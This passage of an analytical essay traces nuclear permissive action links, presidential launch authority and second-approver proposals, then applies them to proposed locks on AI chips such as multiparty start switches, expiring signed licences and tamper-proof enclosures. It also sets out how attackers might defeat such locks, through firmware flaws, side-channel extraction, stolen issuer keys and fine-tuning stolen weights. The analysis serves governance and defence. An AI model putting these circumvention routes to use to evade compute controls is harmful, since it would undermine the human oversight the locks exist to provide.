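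Blair (1992) writes in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* that the Soviet general staff in Moscow held the codes that unlocked strategic weapons and would send them to the missile units only on orders from the president and defense minister. Higher headquarters could also disable launchers electronically. The security of warheads in storage depended more on people, a corps of special custodians outside the normal military chain of command. Moving the tactical weapons was therefore more urgent, since a new government might win over their custodians. Ukraine halted the transfers to Russia in early 1992, saying it could not be sure Russia was destroying the weapons. The transfers resumed in April, after the two countries agreed on a way to verify the destruction, and finished by the beginning of July.

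Ukraine then gradually gained control of the people around the strategic weapons, which a code held in Moscow could not prevent. It paid support personnel, controlled their promotions and required them to swear allegiance. Budjeryn reports that by mid-1993, personnel who had taken the Ukrainian oath were guarding the central warhead storage sites.

The codes kept Ukraine from launching the missiles, but Moscow's control of the command system also made it hard for Ukraine to stop a Russian launch. Ukrainian leaders wanted a "blocking button" that would prevent Russia from firing missiles from Ukrainian soil. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that in April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance, told them they could not add one without Russia's agreement. Blair reported that President Leonid Kravchuk could cut communications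 at the missile army's headquarters in Vinnitsa, but that Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency.

### How long would the locks have held?

In the summer of 1993, Blair estimated in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that Ukraine might be able to bypass the locks and aim the missiles at Russia "within several months". He thought bypassing the locks might be quick and that programming new targets would be the main obstacle. His estimate assumed that Ukraine captured the missile forces intact and that Russia did not interfere.

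Other estimates were somewhat longer. Senior Russian officers told TIME magazine that Ukraine was making an all-out effort to break the codes and would need six months to a year to succeed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites unnamed Western analysts who estimated that gaining full operational control would take 12 to 18 months.

These figures measure slightly different things, because an engineer who can bypass a lock does not need to break its code. They also differ in reliability. Blair had interviewed former Soviet missile officers and stated his assumptions. The Russian officers had an interest in alarming the West, and nobody can check the unnamed analysts' reasoning. Still, even the Russians, who knew the locks best, expected them to hold for months rather than decades.

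Ukraine was unusually well equipped to take control of the missiles on its territory. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built 46 of them, and Khartron had designed the guidance for the other 130. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) concludes that this expertise would have let Ukraine take direct control of parts of the arsenal. Kazakhstan, which had inherited 104 intercontinental missiles, had no missile industry and could not count on the loyalty of the mostly Slavic officers in charge of them. Budjeryn considers it nearly impossible that Kazakhstan could have retargeted the missiles. The same kind of lock can therefore delay one government much longer than another.

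The weapons for Ukraine's bombers might have been the most tempting. Blair thought Ukraine might already have custody of about 670 of these warheads, and TIME noted that the weapons could reach Russia. They too probably had locks with Russian codes. Russia had also removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles, so a Ukrainian engineer who defeated the lock would still have had to replace those parts.

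Defeating the locks would not have given Ukraine a lasting arsenal, because Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the warheads and had no plant to make new ones. Ukrainian scientists calculated in 1993 that they would need five to seven years just to begin enriching uranium. Russia might also have attacked to stop the work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that Russian officials called interference with the command systems of their strategic forces a direct military threat. Defeating the locks would have taken months, giving Moscow time to discover the effort and act.

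There is little evidence that Ukraine seriously tried. TIME concluded that Ukraine had almost certainly decided to become a nuclear power, but later research in Ukrainian archives suggests otherwise. When Kravchuk met his defense officials and nuclear experts in April 1992, they mainly discussed how to dismantle the missiles safely. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament who had commanded a missile division, was one of very few people who openly argued for keeping the weapons to deter an attack. Most leaders who wanted to delay giving them up hoped for money, security guarantees and recognition as Russia's equal. Many records remain secret, so historians could have missed a small technical effort, but they probably would not have missed a national decision to build a nuclear force.

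Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in December 1994. The last warheads had left by 1996, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. Ukraine had therefore had strategic weapons on its territory for more than four years, over twice the longest estimate of how long it would need to take control of them. The locks made any attempt to take control slow and dangerous while the governments negotiated, but they cannot alone explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons.

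Blair thought all these locks worked "for only a finite length of time" and that someone could eventually bypass almost any safeguard. Specialists made stronger claims for category D and F locks. Ukraine's experience does not disprove those claims, because its weapons had Soviet locks that nobody is known to have attacked, but no public evidence confirms them either. A government that loses a weapon should therefore count on the lock only to give it time to recover the weapon. Even if nobody could ever open the lock, the new owner would still have the plutonium and uranium inside the weapon.

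## The people who hold the codes

PALs were designed to stop rebels, launch crews and thieves, who all lacked codes held by others. The government of Ukraine lacked them too. A PAL does not protect against a president who misuses the power to have the codes sent, or against the officers who keep them. It enforces the chain of command by making subordinates wait for their superiors, but it does not divide power among the people at the top.

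### How one person came to decide

Sole authority, the rule that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, began as a restraint on the military. According to Knight-Boyle, President Truman had little part in the order that sent the first atomic bombs to Japan. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote back that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President".

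In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody of the weapons. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks, so keeping them in civilian hands was the only physical way to enforce his decision. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the use of atomic weapons to the president.

Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in half an hour, the main argument for the rule became that one person can decide faster than several. The rule's legal basis is weaker than the practice suggests. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that no American statute specifies who may order a nuclear strike, and that the Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress. Kennedy said in 1962 that the president had this decision for historical rather than logical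 reasons.

### Why nobody else has a veto

Only the Pentagon war room and alternate command centers hold the codes that go into a launch order, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). The president does not have the codes that unlock the weapons. One of the alternate centers belongs to U.S. Strategic Command, which is in charge of the long-range nuclear forces.

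To order a launch, the president therefore depends on the officers in the war room, who have the codes but no authority to use them on their own. In principle, they could block a launch by refusing to send the order. They could also send an order that no president gave, because crews who find matching codes assume it came from the president. The lock prevents neither, so the system relies on these officers to confirm the president's identity and then do as the president says.

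Blair says that the defense secretary can only offer advice on the order, if the president asks for it, though many people believe that the secretary must confirm it. In January 1962, Kennedy asked whether he could order a strike by calling the Pentagon's war room without first consulting the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs, and what he would have to say, according to a memorandum cited in Rudesill's *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*. Blair also reports that during exercises and real missile alerts, notification often failed to reach advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command took part.

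Military law requires officers to refuse an illegal order, but it gives them no right to refuse a lawful one they consider disastrous. In wartime, the penalty for disobeying a lawful order can be death. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called about nuclear weapons when no crisis was evident, he would ask what was happening and why they were having the conversation. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

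Those questions would probably slow a president who ordered a strike on an ordinary day. They offer less protection in a war, when a strike is easier to justify. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He considered it lawful if planners could show it would have that effect.

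Any objection would also have to come before the order went out. The Pentagon normally sends a launch order straight to the crews, and Strategic Command receives it at the same moment. Blair thinks an attempt by the command to cancel the order would almost certainly arrive too late. The crews would not know why the president had given the order, so they could not judge whether it was legal.

### Schlesinger's reported instructions in 1974

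In the summer of 1974, as Congress considered impeaching him over Watergate, President Nixon told visiting legislators that he could pick up the telephone and "in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead". The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025) attributes this account to Charles Rose, a congressman. According to the article, Nixon was probably describing the burden of his office rather than making a threat.

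In response, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to clear any nuclear order from Nixon with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. If officers had complied, Nixon would have needed a second person's consent, which the law did not require.

The evidence for this is weak. The New York Times published an early version of the story on 25 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned. According to TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are 'Thwarting' Him*, an unnamed Pentagon official told the newspaper that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to obstruct the constitutional process. That fear was mainly about troops, and the official called it hypothetical.

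Taylor, writing for a popular military history magazine, quotes Schlesinger as later saying that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to bring him every White House order at once. Taylor presents a later remark by Brown as confirmation, but in it Brown said that normal procedure would already have kept a president from getting an order to the forces without the Pentagon's knowledge.

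The historian Stanley Kutler rejected the story in *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* (History News Network). He found that it came from Schlesinger alone and that no document supported it. Brown had sent commanders a message on 8 August advising greater vigilance, and Schlesinger's message the next day only pledged loyalty to the new president, Gerald Ford. Officers Kutler interviewed in the 1980s called Schlesinger's message ridiculous or insulting.

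Some journalists reply that Schlesinger would not have risked putting such instructions in writing. That is plausible, so the lack of documents does not disprove the story. Schlesinger probably asked Brown to tell him about unusual orders, but there is much less support for the claim that he made nuclear orders subject to his own or Kissinger's approval.

Even if he did, the war room still had the codes, and its officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger over Nixon. General Milley took a similar step in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, when he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. His case is better documented because he defended his actions before Congress. An opinion article in The Japan Times (2021) describes him as knowingly "pulling a Schlesinger", but leaves open whether he tried to take over civilian authority or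 only wanted to stay informed.

### Commanders with authority and codes

On the day Nixon resigned, Ford put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* traces these instructions to the Eisenhower administration. They were apparently a version of Eisenhower's predelegation of nuclear authority to commanders.

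Eisenhower first gave air defense forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States in April 1956. Feaver and Geers consider this the easiest kind of predelegation to defend. Air defense weapons are useful for only a very short time, and most would have exploded over the United States and Canada rather than enemy territory. By 1959 Eisenhower had extended the permission to other major attacks if commanders could not reach the president in time. Up to seven senior commanders had such authority between his presidency and Ford's.

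The reason for predelegation was fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. By some public estimates, leaders in Washington would have less than 200 seconds of warning if a submarine near the coast fired a missile. They might have no warning of a bomb smuggled into the city. The law provides a line of successors to the president, but one attack could kill many of them, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Predelegation was also far cheaper than building communications that could survive any attack.

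The lock could not stop a commander who had both the permission and the codes. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Norstad had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Kennedy had ordered PALs for NATO's weapons a few months earlier, but most were not yet in place. If they had been, and Norstad's headquarters had held the codes, the locks would have restrained every unit below him but not Norstad himself.

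Eisenhower's 1959 instructions allowed commanders to respond only after a major attack. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command in the 1950s, had given the government reason to doubt that they would respect that condition. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who faced substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Kennedy left the existing instructions in place. Until 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers persuaded him to let commanders retaliate against only one of the two countries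 and to have them answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

Later presidents withdrew these permissions as warning systems and communications improved. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the government had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. The last known permission, for the commander of North American air defense, ended in 1992. Feaver and Geers are less certain than Knight-Boyle that predelegation has ended entirely, since the public does not know whether secret permissions remain.

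### Proposals for a second person's consent

Now that predelegation has apparently ended, attention has returned to the president. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that Trump's psychological characteristics increased the risk of nuclear use. Proposals to require another person's approval are much older. Most apply only to first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has used nuclear weapons, because a president under missile attack would have no time to seek approval.

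One group of proposals gives the decision to Congress. A bill introduced by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The best argument for it is that a nuclear first strike starts a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

But a vote might take too long if, for example, North Korea seemed about to launch. An enemy that heard Congress debating a first strike might also attack before the vote. Wellerstein suspects that none of the supporters of such bills expect Congress ever to approve a first strike, which would make the bills a ban on first use under another name. Blair worries instead that Congress might give its approval and leave the president free to make a terrible decision later in the crisis.

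In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president seek approval from a committee of congressional leaders, which would be faster than a vote of Congress. The president would still have to consult about a dozen people and persuade a majority. H.R. 8902, a pending bill listed by the Congressional Research Service, would require only that the defense secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared.

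Cabinet officers could act more quickly. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the defense secretary confirm that a first-use order came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. The first check would help against hackers who forged an order. The second would bring a lawyer into the decision, which current procedures do not clearly do. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, and a legal order can still be a catastrophic mistake.

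Wellerstein describes a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists that would require the president to get the agreement of the two officials first in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the House speaker. The president cannot fire either of them. If they could not be reached within a reasonable time, the president could act alone. However, the speaker is a member of Congress and might belong to the opposing party, so a veto over a military order could be challenged as unconstitutional.

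Knight-Boyle doubts that any official's veto over the commander in chief would survive such a challenge. Rudesill thinks Congress has more room to legislate, since it already sets rules for covert action and foreign surveillance. Rudesill would use that power to require deliberation before first use, without adding a second vote. Such a law might not stop a determined president, but it would give officers stronger grounds to resist.

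Wellerstein makes a strong argument against keeping the current system. People who trust generals to refuse a mad order already rely on a veto, but an informal one held by the military. Giving a civilian a formal veto would weaken civilian control less. This answers the objection that a second approver is undemocratic, but not the concern about speed.

The objection about deterrence can be put in numbers. Rudesill reports the theory that requiring two officials to agree doubles an enemy's chance of preventing a response. Suppose an attack leaves each official dead or out of reach with probability *p*, independently of the others. If both of two officials must approve, the chance that approval is impossible is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². For small values of *p*, this is nearly double. If any two of three officials are enough, it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at 5 percent, the results are:

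| Approval needed from | Chance that approval is impossible |
|---|---:|
| One official | 5% |
| Both of two officials | 9.8% |
| All of three officials | 14.3% |
| Any two of three officials | 0.7% |

The doubling argument is therefore a valid objection to rules that require everyone to agree, but not to a rule with a spare approver. In practice, a spare would help less than this suggests, because one warhead could kill all three officials if they were together, and because a president has successors.

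### Launch rules in other countries

Russia is thought to use a two-out-of-three rule. The table gives the arrangements as Wellerstein understood them in 2019. Secrecy makes many of the details uncertain.

| Country | Who must approve | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers have no formal veto |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | The military is meant to have no discretion |
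| France | President and the head of the president's military staff | The officer may be able only to confirm an order, not to start one |
| Russia | Two of three: president, defense minister, chief of the general staff | The president's approval may or may not be essential |
| Israel | Prime minister and defense minister | Another minister takes part if one person holds both posts |
| China | Heads of two committees | One person headed both |
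| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | The path of the order is unclear |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, as head of the command authority | The path of the order is unclear |

The Russian president, defense minister and chief of the general staff each carry a communications case that can be used to authorize a strike. If any two of them can authorize one together, Russia could still respond after losing its president, but the other two could also launch without the president's agreement. Requiring the president to be one of the two would prevent such a launch but weaken the protection against a decapitation strike.

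In France, the president reportedly has half of the codes needed to unlock the weapons, and the head of the president's military staff has the other half. This gives the officer a physical veto, which no American official formally has. But the officer works in the president's office and may find it hard to refuse.

China's arrangement requires two approvers, but a person who holds both posts can approve alone. Israel's rule guards against this by bringing in another minister.

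### Could a lock enforce a second vote?

France's reported arrangement suggests that it could. The United States could, for instance, give half of each long unlock code to the attorney general and remove that half from the war room. Officers who wanted to obey the president could not then unlock the weapons without the attorney general's half. A statute alone would not stop them, because officers in a war room that had the complete codes could still send them, especially if the president told them that the statute was unconstitutional.

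The difficulty is the exception for an enemy attack. If the president must be able to act alone when missiles are on their way, the complete codes have to be available within minutes. A PAL cannot detect an attack, so someone, probably one of the president's subordinates, would have to decide whether the exception applied. A timer would remove the need for this judgment, as it does for a lone Minuteman crew, but it would have to expire in less than the ten minutes or so that a president might have. A president who was not responding to an attack could wait that long too. Without the exception, the weapons would stay locked if the attorney general died in the attack.

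A lock also cannot make its code holders independent of the president. A president could dismiss an attorney general who refused and appoint someone more willing, or order the military to change the codes. The law would have to specify who could hold each half of the code and who could replace that person, and officers would have to follow the law even if the president objected. The lock would still make evasion harder, because recoding the weapons would presumably take time and require many more people than the few in the war room.

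## Locks proposed for AI chips and data centres

Proposals for AI compute also include locks that require a second person's consent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests a "start switch" for the riskiest AI training runs that would work only if several parties agreed, and cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and the most capable models need thousands of specialized chips working together for it.

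Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because it is physical. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a large cluster of chips uses a lot of power, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Sastry and colleagues nevertheless called this kind of technical enforcement "highly speculative". They thought a start switch might be justified only in extreme scenarios, and they disagreed among themselves about which of their paper's measures, if any, were desirable.

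### A start switch with several keyholders

A compute lock is a mechanism that stops AI chips from doing some or all work without authorization. In one proposed scheme, a chip would begin a large job only if every required party, called a keyholder, had digitally signed an approval for it. Sastry and colleagues mention regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible keyholders.

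They describe PALs as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon, but a PAL checks a code, and one person who has the whole code can open it. The need for several people comes from handling rules, such as the two-person rule, and from other equipment, such as the voting system for Minuteman missiles. Even when a combination was split between two people, either could open the lock alone after learning the other half.

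PALs are a good precedent for a government leaving a device in distant hands while withholding permission to use it. They are poor evidence that a lock can make leaders share a decision, since the American president still decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons. The two-person rule is a closer match for multiparty control, and Ansari (2026) makes that comparison in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A chip that counted signatures would go further than either nuclear measure, because the lock itself would require several approvals.

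Multiparty control spreads power by stopping one developer from taking a large risk alone, but Sastry and colleagues warned that it also gives enormous power to everyone who can veto a technical advance. They added that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked progress, sometimes toward the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

Designers can weaken each keyholder's veto by setting a threshold, so that the lock opens once *k* of the *n* keyholders approve. Blocking a run then takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five keyholders, one refusal is enough if all five must approve, but blocking takes three refusals if any three can approve the run. The lower threshold also helps a thief, who needs to steal three keys instead of five.

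Keyholders must also understand what they are approving. A launch crew only has to recognize a valid order, but an auditor judging a training run needs details that the developer may want to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to show that a run stays below a size limit without disclosing its exact size. Ansari reports that such proofs are still too inefficient to check how a large model was trained.

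According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control. Designers have not settled how to choose the keyholders, how to manage their keys, or what the chips should do when a keyholder does not respond. The last problem is a version of the always/never dilemma and also arose in the nuclear debate over a second approver.

### Permission that runs out

A signed licence is a digitally signed permission, limited to a period or an amount of computing, that a chip checks. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes licences that contain both a computing budget and an expiry date, and that chips can check without connecting to a network.

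In a typical design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the organization that issues licences. If the issuer approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence containing the random number, the budget and the expiry date. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. Because the random number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. A counter reduces the budget as the chip works. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip stops or slows down. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut the chip's performance to 1 percent of normal.

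This is public-key cryptography, which PALs apparently never used. The chip needs only the public key, so a thief who takes the chip apart cannot produce new licences. An expiry date requires a clock that the chip's owner cannot turn back. A budget does not need a clock, but the chip must keep a record of how much it has used, even after losing power.

Expiry limits the harm from a stolen approval. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Just after new licences arrive, an intruder takes control of the chips and starts an unauthorized training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 116 days at full speed. The issuer discovers this and refuses to renew the licences, but cannot cancel the ones it has already sent.

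| Length of licence | Most operations the intruder can get | Share of the run | Renewals per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 78% | About 4 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 26% | About 12 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 52 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.9% | 365 |

A budget can limit the harm even when the expiry date is far away. If the 30-day licences together allow only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the intruder can complete 5 percent of the run before the budget runs out in about six days, whereas a stolen PAL code works until someone changes it. The legitimate owner would also need a new budget every six days when working at full speed.

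Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing originally used to train the model. An intruder with a stolen model and a one-day licence might therefore have enough computing time to adapt the model for harmful use. Licence expiry also does not help if someone steals the issuer's private key, because the thief can then sign new licences indefinitely. Requiring signatures from several keyholders makes that theft harder.

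Short licences make the chips more dependent on the issuer. If licences lasted one day and the issuer went offline for a day, every chip that relied on it would stop, whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or a political dispute.

Chandra and colleagues would make renewal a recurring vote on whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can keep running. The people it affects would vote by contributing a special currency for or against it. Starting the agent would require at least as large a margin of support as keeping it running, and a separately certified safety limit would cap its computing budget regardless of its support. The scheme excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, the kind that most concerns people who cite nuclear locks.

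### Where to put the lock

A licence is useless if the chip can run without checking it. The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs to work. PAL designers likewise put the lock across a path that every detonation requires. Each of Petrie's blocks would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

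An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to restore the whole chip. But each block is exposed on the chip's surface, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against someone who measures the block's power use or disturbs its voltage.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which encloses the AI chip and its memory in a single tamper-proof case with a second, general-purpose chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can keep records, encrypt data and enforce rules. It could, for example, block any job above a certain size that lacks a current licence.

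The guarantee processor would need an update to its firmware (built-in software), perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if the update did not arrive. Whoever controlled the updates, whether the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments, could therefore change the rules later. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips could require several governments to approve a large new training run, which would combine a licence, a sealed case and a threshold of signatures.

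If someone tried to open the case, sensors would make both chips erase their secrets, including the private key that the device uses to prove its identity. Designers could also have the sensors blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. This resembles the active protection in nuclear weapons. Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A hacker who broke into the update system then couldn't destroy thousands of chips at once, but might still be able to block them.

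The design has a single point of failure, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

Trust between countries is a separate problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that companies usually design security features for lower-stakes commercial uses and rush new chips to market. Governments might also fear a hidden weakness. Some people suspect the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and a physical case is harder to check for such flaws than a mathematical method.

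Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the whole design, or having rivals develop it together and justify each choice. If the rivals could not cooperate, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only if the two produced matching outputs. The blocs could also put one protective case inside another. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the added cost from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they consider bearable. But a fault in either processor would stop the chip, so the extra protection against misuse would make authorized use less reliable.

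### Attackers and the protection each calls for

Wiesner told Kennedy in 1962 that a lock good enough to stop one disturbed person might not stop a foreign power. Ansari applies similar reasoning to chips and divides attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | Realistic methods | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence fees or reporting rules | Altering firmware, disguising jobs, exploiting flaws in the licence check | Signed firmware, a startup process that rejects altered software, and an identity built into the chip |
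| Well-funded groups outside government | Extracting secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals, or disturbing its voltage to corrupt the licence check | Physical protection that makes breaking the lock more expensive than complying |
| Governments with specialized chip laboratories | Rewiring individual chips, or planting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture | Tampering that leaves evidence for inspectors, and registries that reveal missing or altered chips |

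Compute locks have an advantage over nuclear locks against the most capable attackers. A government that spends months defeating the lock on one stolen bomb gains a nuclear weapon, but a large AI training run needs thousands of chips, and rewiring each one could also take months. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government could alter that many individually.

Some attacks work on many chips at once. A flaw in the firmware may affect every chip of the same model, and a weakness added at the factory can affect an entire production run. An attacker who stole a licence issuer's private key could unlock every chip that accepts that issuer's licences.

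Petrie and colleagues, who designed flexHEG, want the case to resist tampering by governments, while Ansari considers it enough for the tampering to leave evidence. Ansari compares this to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Ansari's standard is easier to meet and probably adequate for countries that want to stay in an agreement. It is much weaker against a government that has decided to leave the agreement or refuses to admit inspectors.

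### Products on sale and designs on paper

Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of the parts a lock would need. Nvidia fixes secret keys in the chip during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can also prove to another computer that its software is genuine, and it has counters that track the operations it performs. Nvidia built these features mainly for cloud customers, who share equipment and do not want others to see their data. They do not protect the chip's operation from someone who can physically tamper with it, and the owner can access the counters through the firmware.

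Intel has already sold a form of permission-based chip control, a service that unlocks extra features on its processors. But Ansari says chip off-switches and flexHEG still need research, and classes multiparty control as speculative. Published estimates that Ansari cites suggest leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A program that began now might therefore take five and a half to eight years.

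Checking a chip's location is much closer to routine use. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers. Researchers have estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

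Nvidia's software for managing groups of chips can detect where they are. It was optional for customers when Nvidia introduced it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported. That made it unlikely to catch smugglers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has now decided to require its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits.

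Location software lets the government see where a chip is but does not control what the chip does. Nvidia told CNBC that the fleet software did not let the company or anyone else disable a chip, according to a report carried by Vietnam Star.

### Legislation and Nvidia's objection

Congress is considering similar location checks. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the computer company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The bill would have the Commerce Department establish security mechanisms for advanced chips that American companies export, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*.

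Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options for tracking, which include inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require location checks from some customers, which makes his account more believable.

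PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a version of the bill that would require location verification within 180 days. The Commerce Department would also have a year to study stronger measures, including tamper prevention and ways to verify what a chip is doing, and could require some of them within another two years. That study might lead to a compute lock, but the bill does not require one.

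Other measures involve no locks and, in nuclear terms, are mainly about custody. They try to keep chips out of the wrong hands but do little to control chips that get there. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell models to China for at least 18 months.

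Senator Banks's office said in July that the Senate's annual defense bill would include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add three export-control bills to the final package. These are probably the same three. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and observers expected its text within days.

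Nvidia objects much more strongly to a lock that could stop its chips. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers access and create other vulnerabilities.

This is a strong argument against a secret feature that lets someone shut down a chip remotely. It is weaker against a published design with signed licences, which has no shutdown command for a hacker to send. But an issuer can have much the same effect by withholding a licence renewal, and a hacker who disables the issuer can stop the chips without attacking them directly. Separately, Ansari expects many foreign governments to reject a system that lets the United States or any other country turn off their computers.

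### How compute differs from a bomb

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life, and in peacetime nobody loses anything if the code fails to arrive. AI chips are in constant use, so a compute lock has to work correctly every hour, and the chips' owner notices each failure at once. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, for example, wrongly stopping 10,000 chips for a day costs $480,000. Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman locks set to zeros for years mainly because it feared a failed launch, and a data centre operator losing money every hour would also have reason to demand a bypass.

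A PAL's task is also simpler, because the code is either right or wrong and almost every use of the weapon without permission is unacceptable. The same AI chips can be used for medical research or to train a dangerous model, so a lock that allows one and forbids the other has to distinguish between them. Software has identified AI training among other kinds of computing with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Identifying a job as training also does not show whether the resulting model will be dangerous. A lock that controls only the amount of computing avoids this judgment, but it also stops some harmless projects and misses some small, dangerous ones.

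Training an AI model produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them to other hardware, where a lock on the original chips has no effect. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor encrypt the weights before they leave the chip, so that only approved devices could use them. This might protect models trained on such chips, but not weights that a company has already published, because nobody can recall them.

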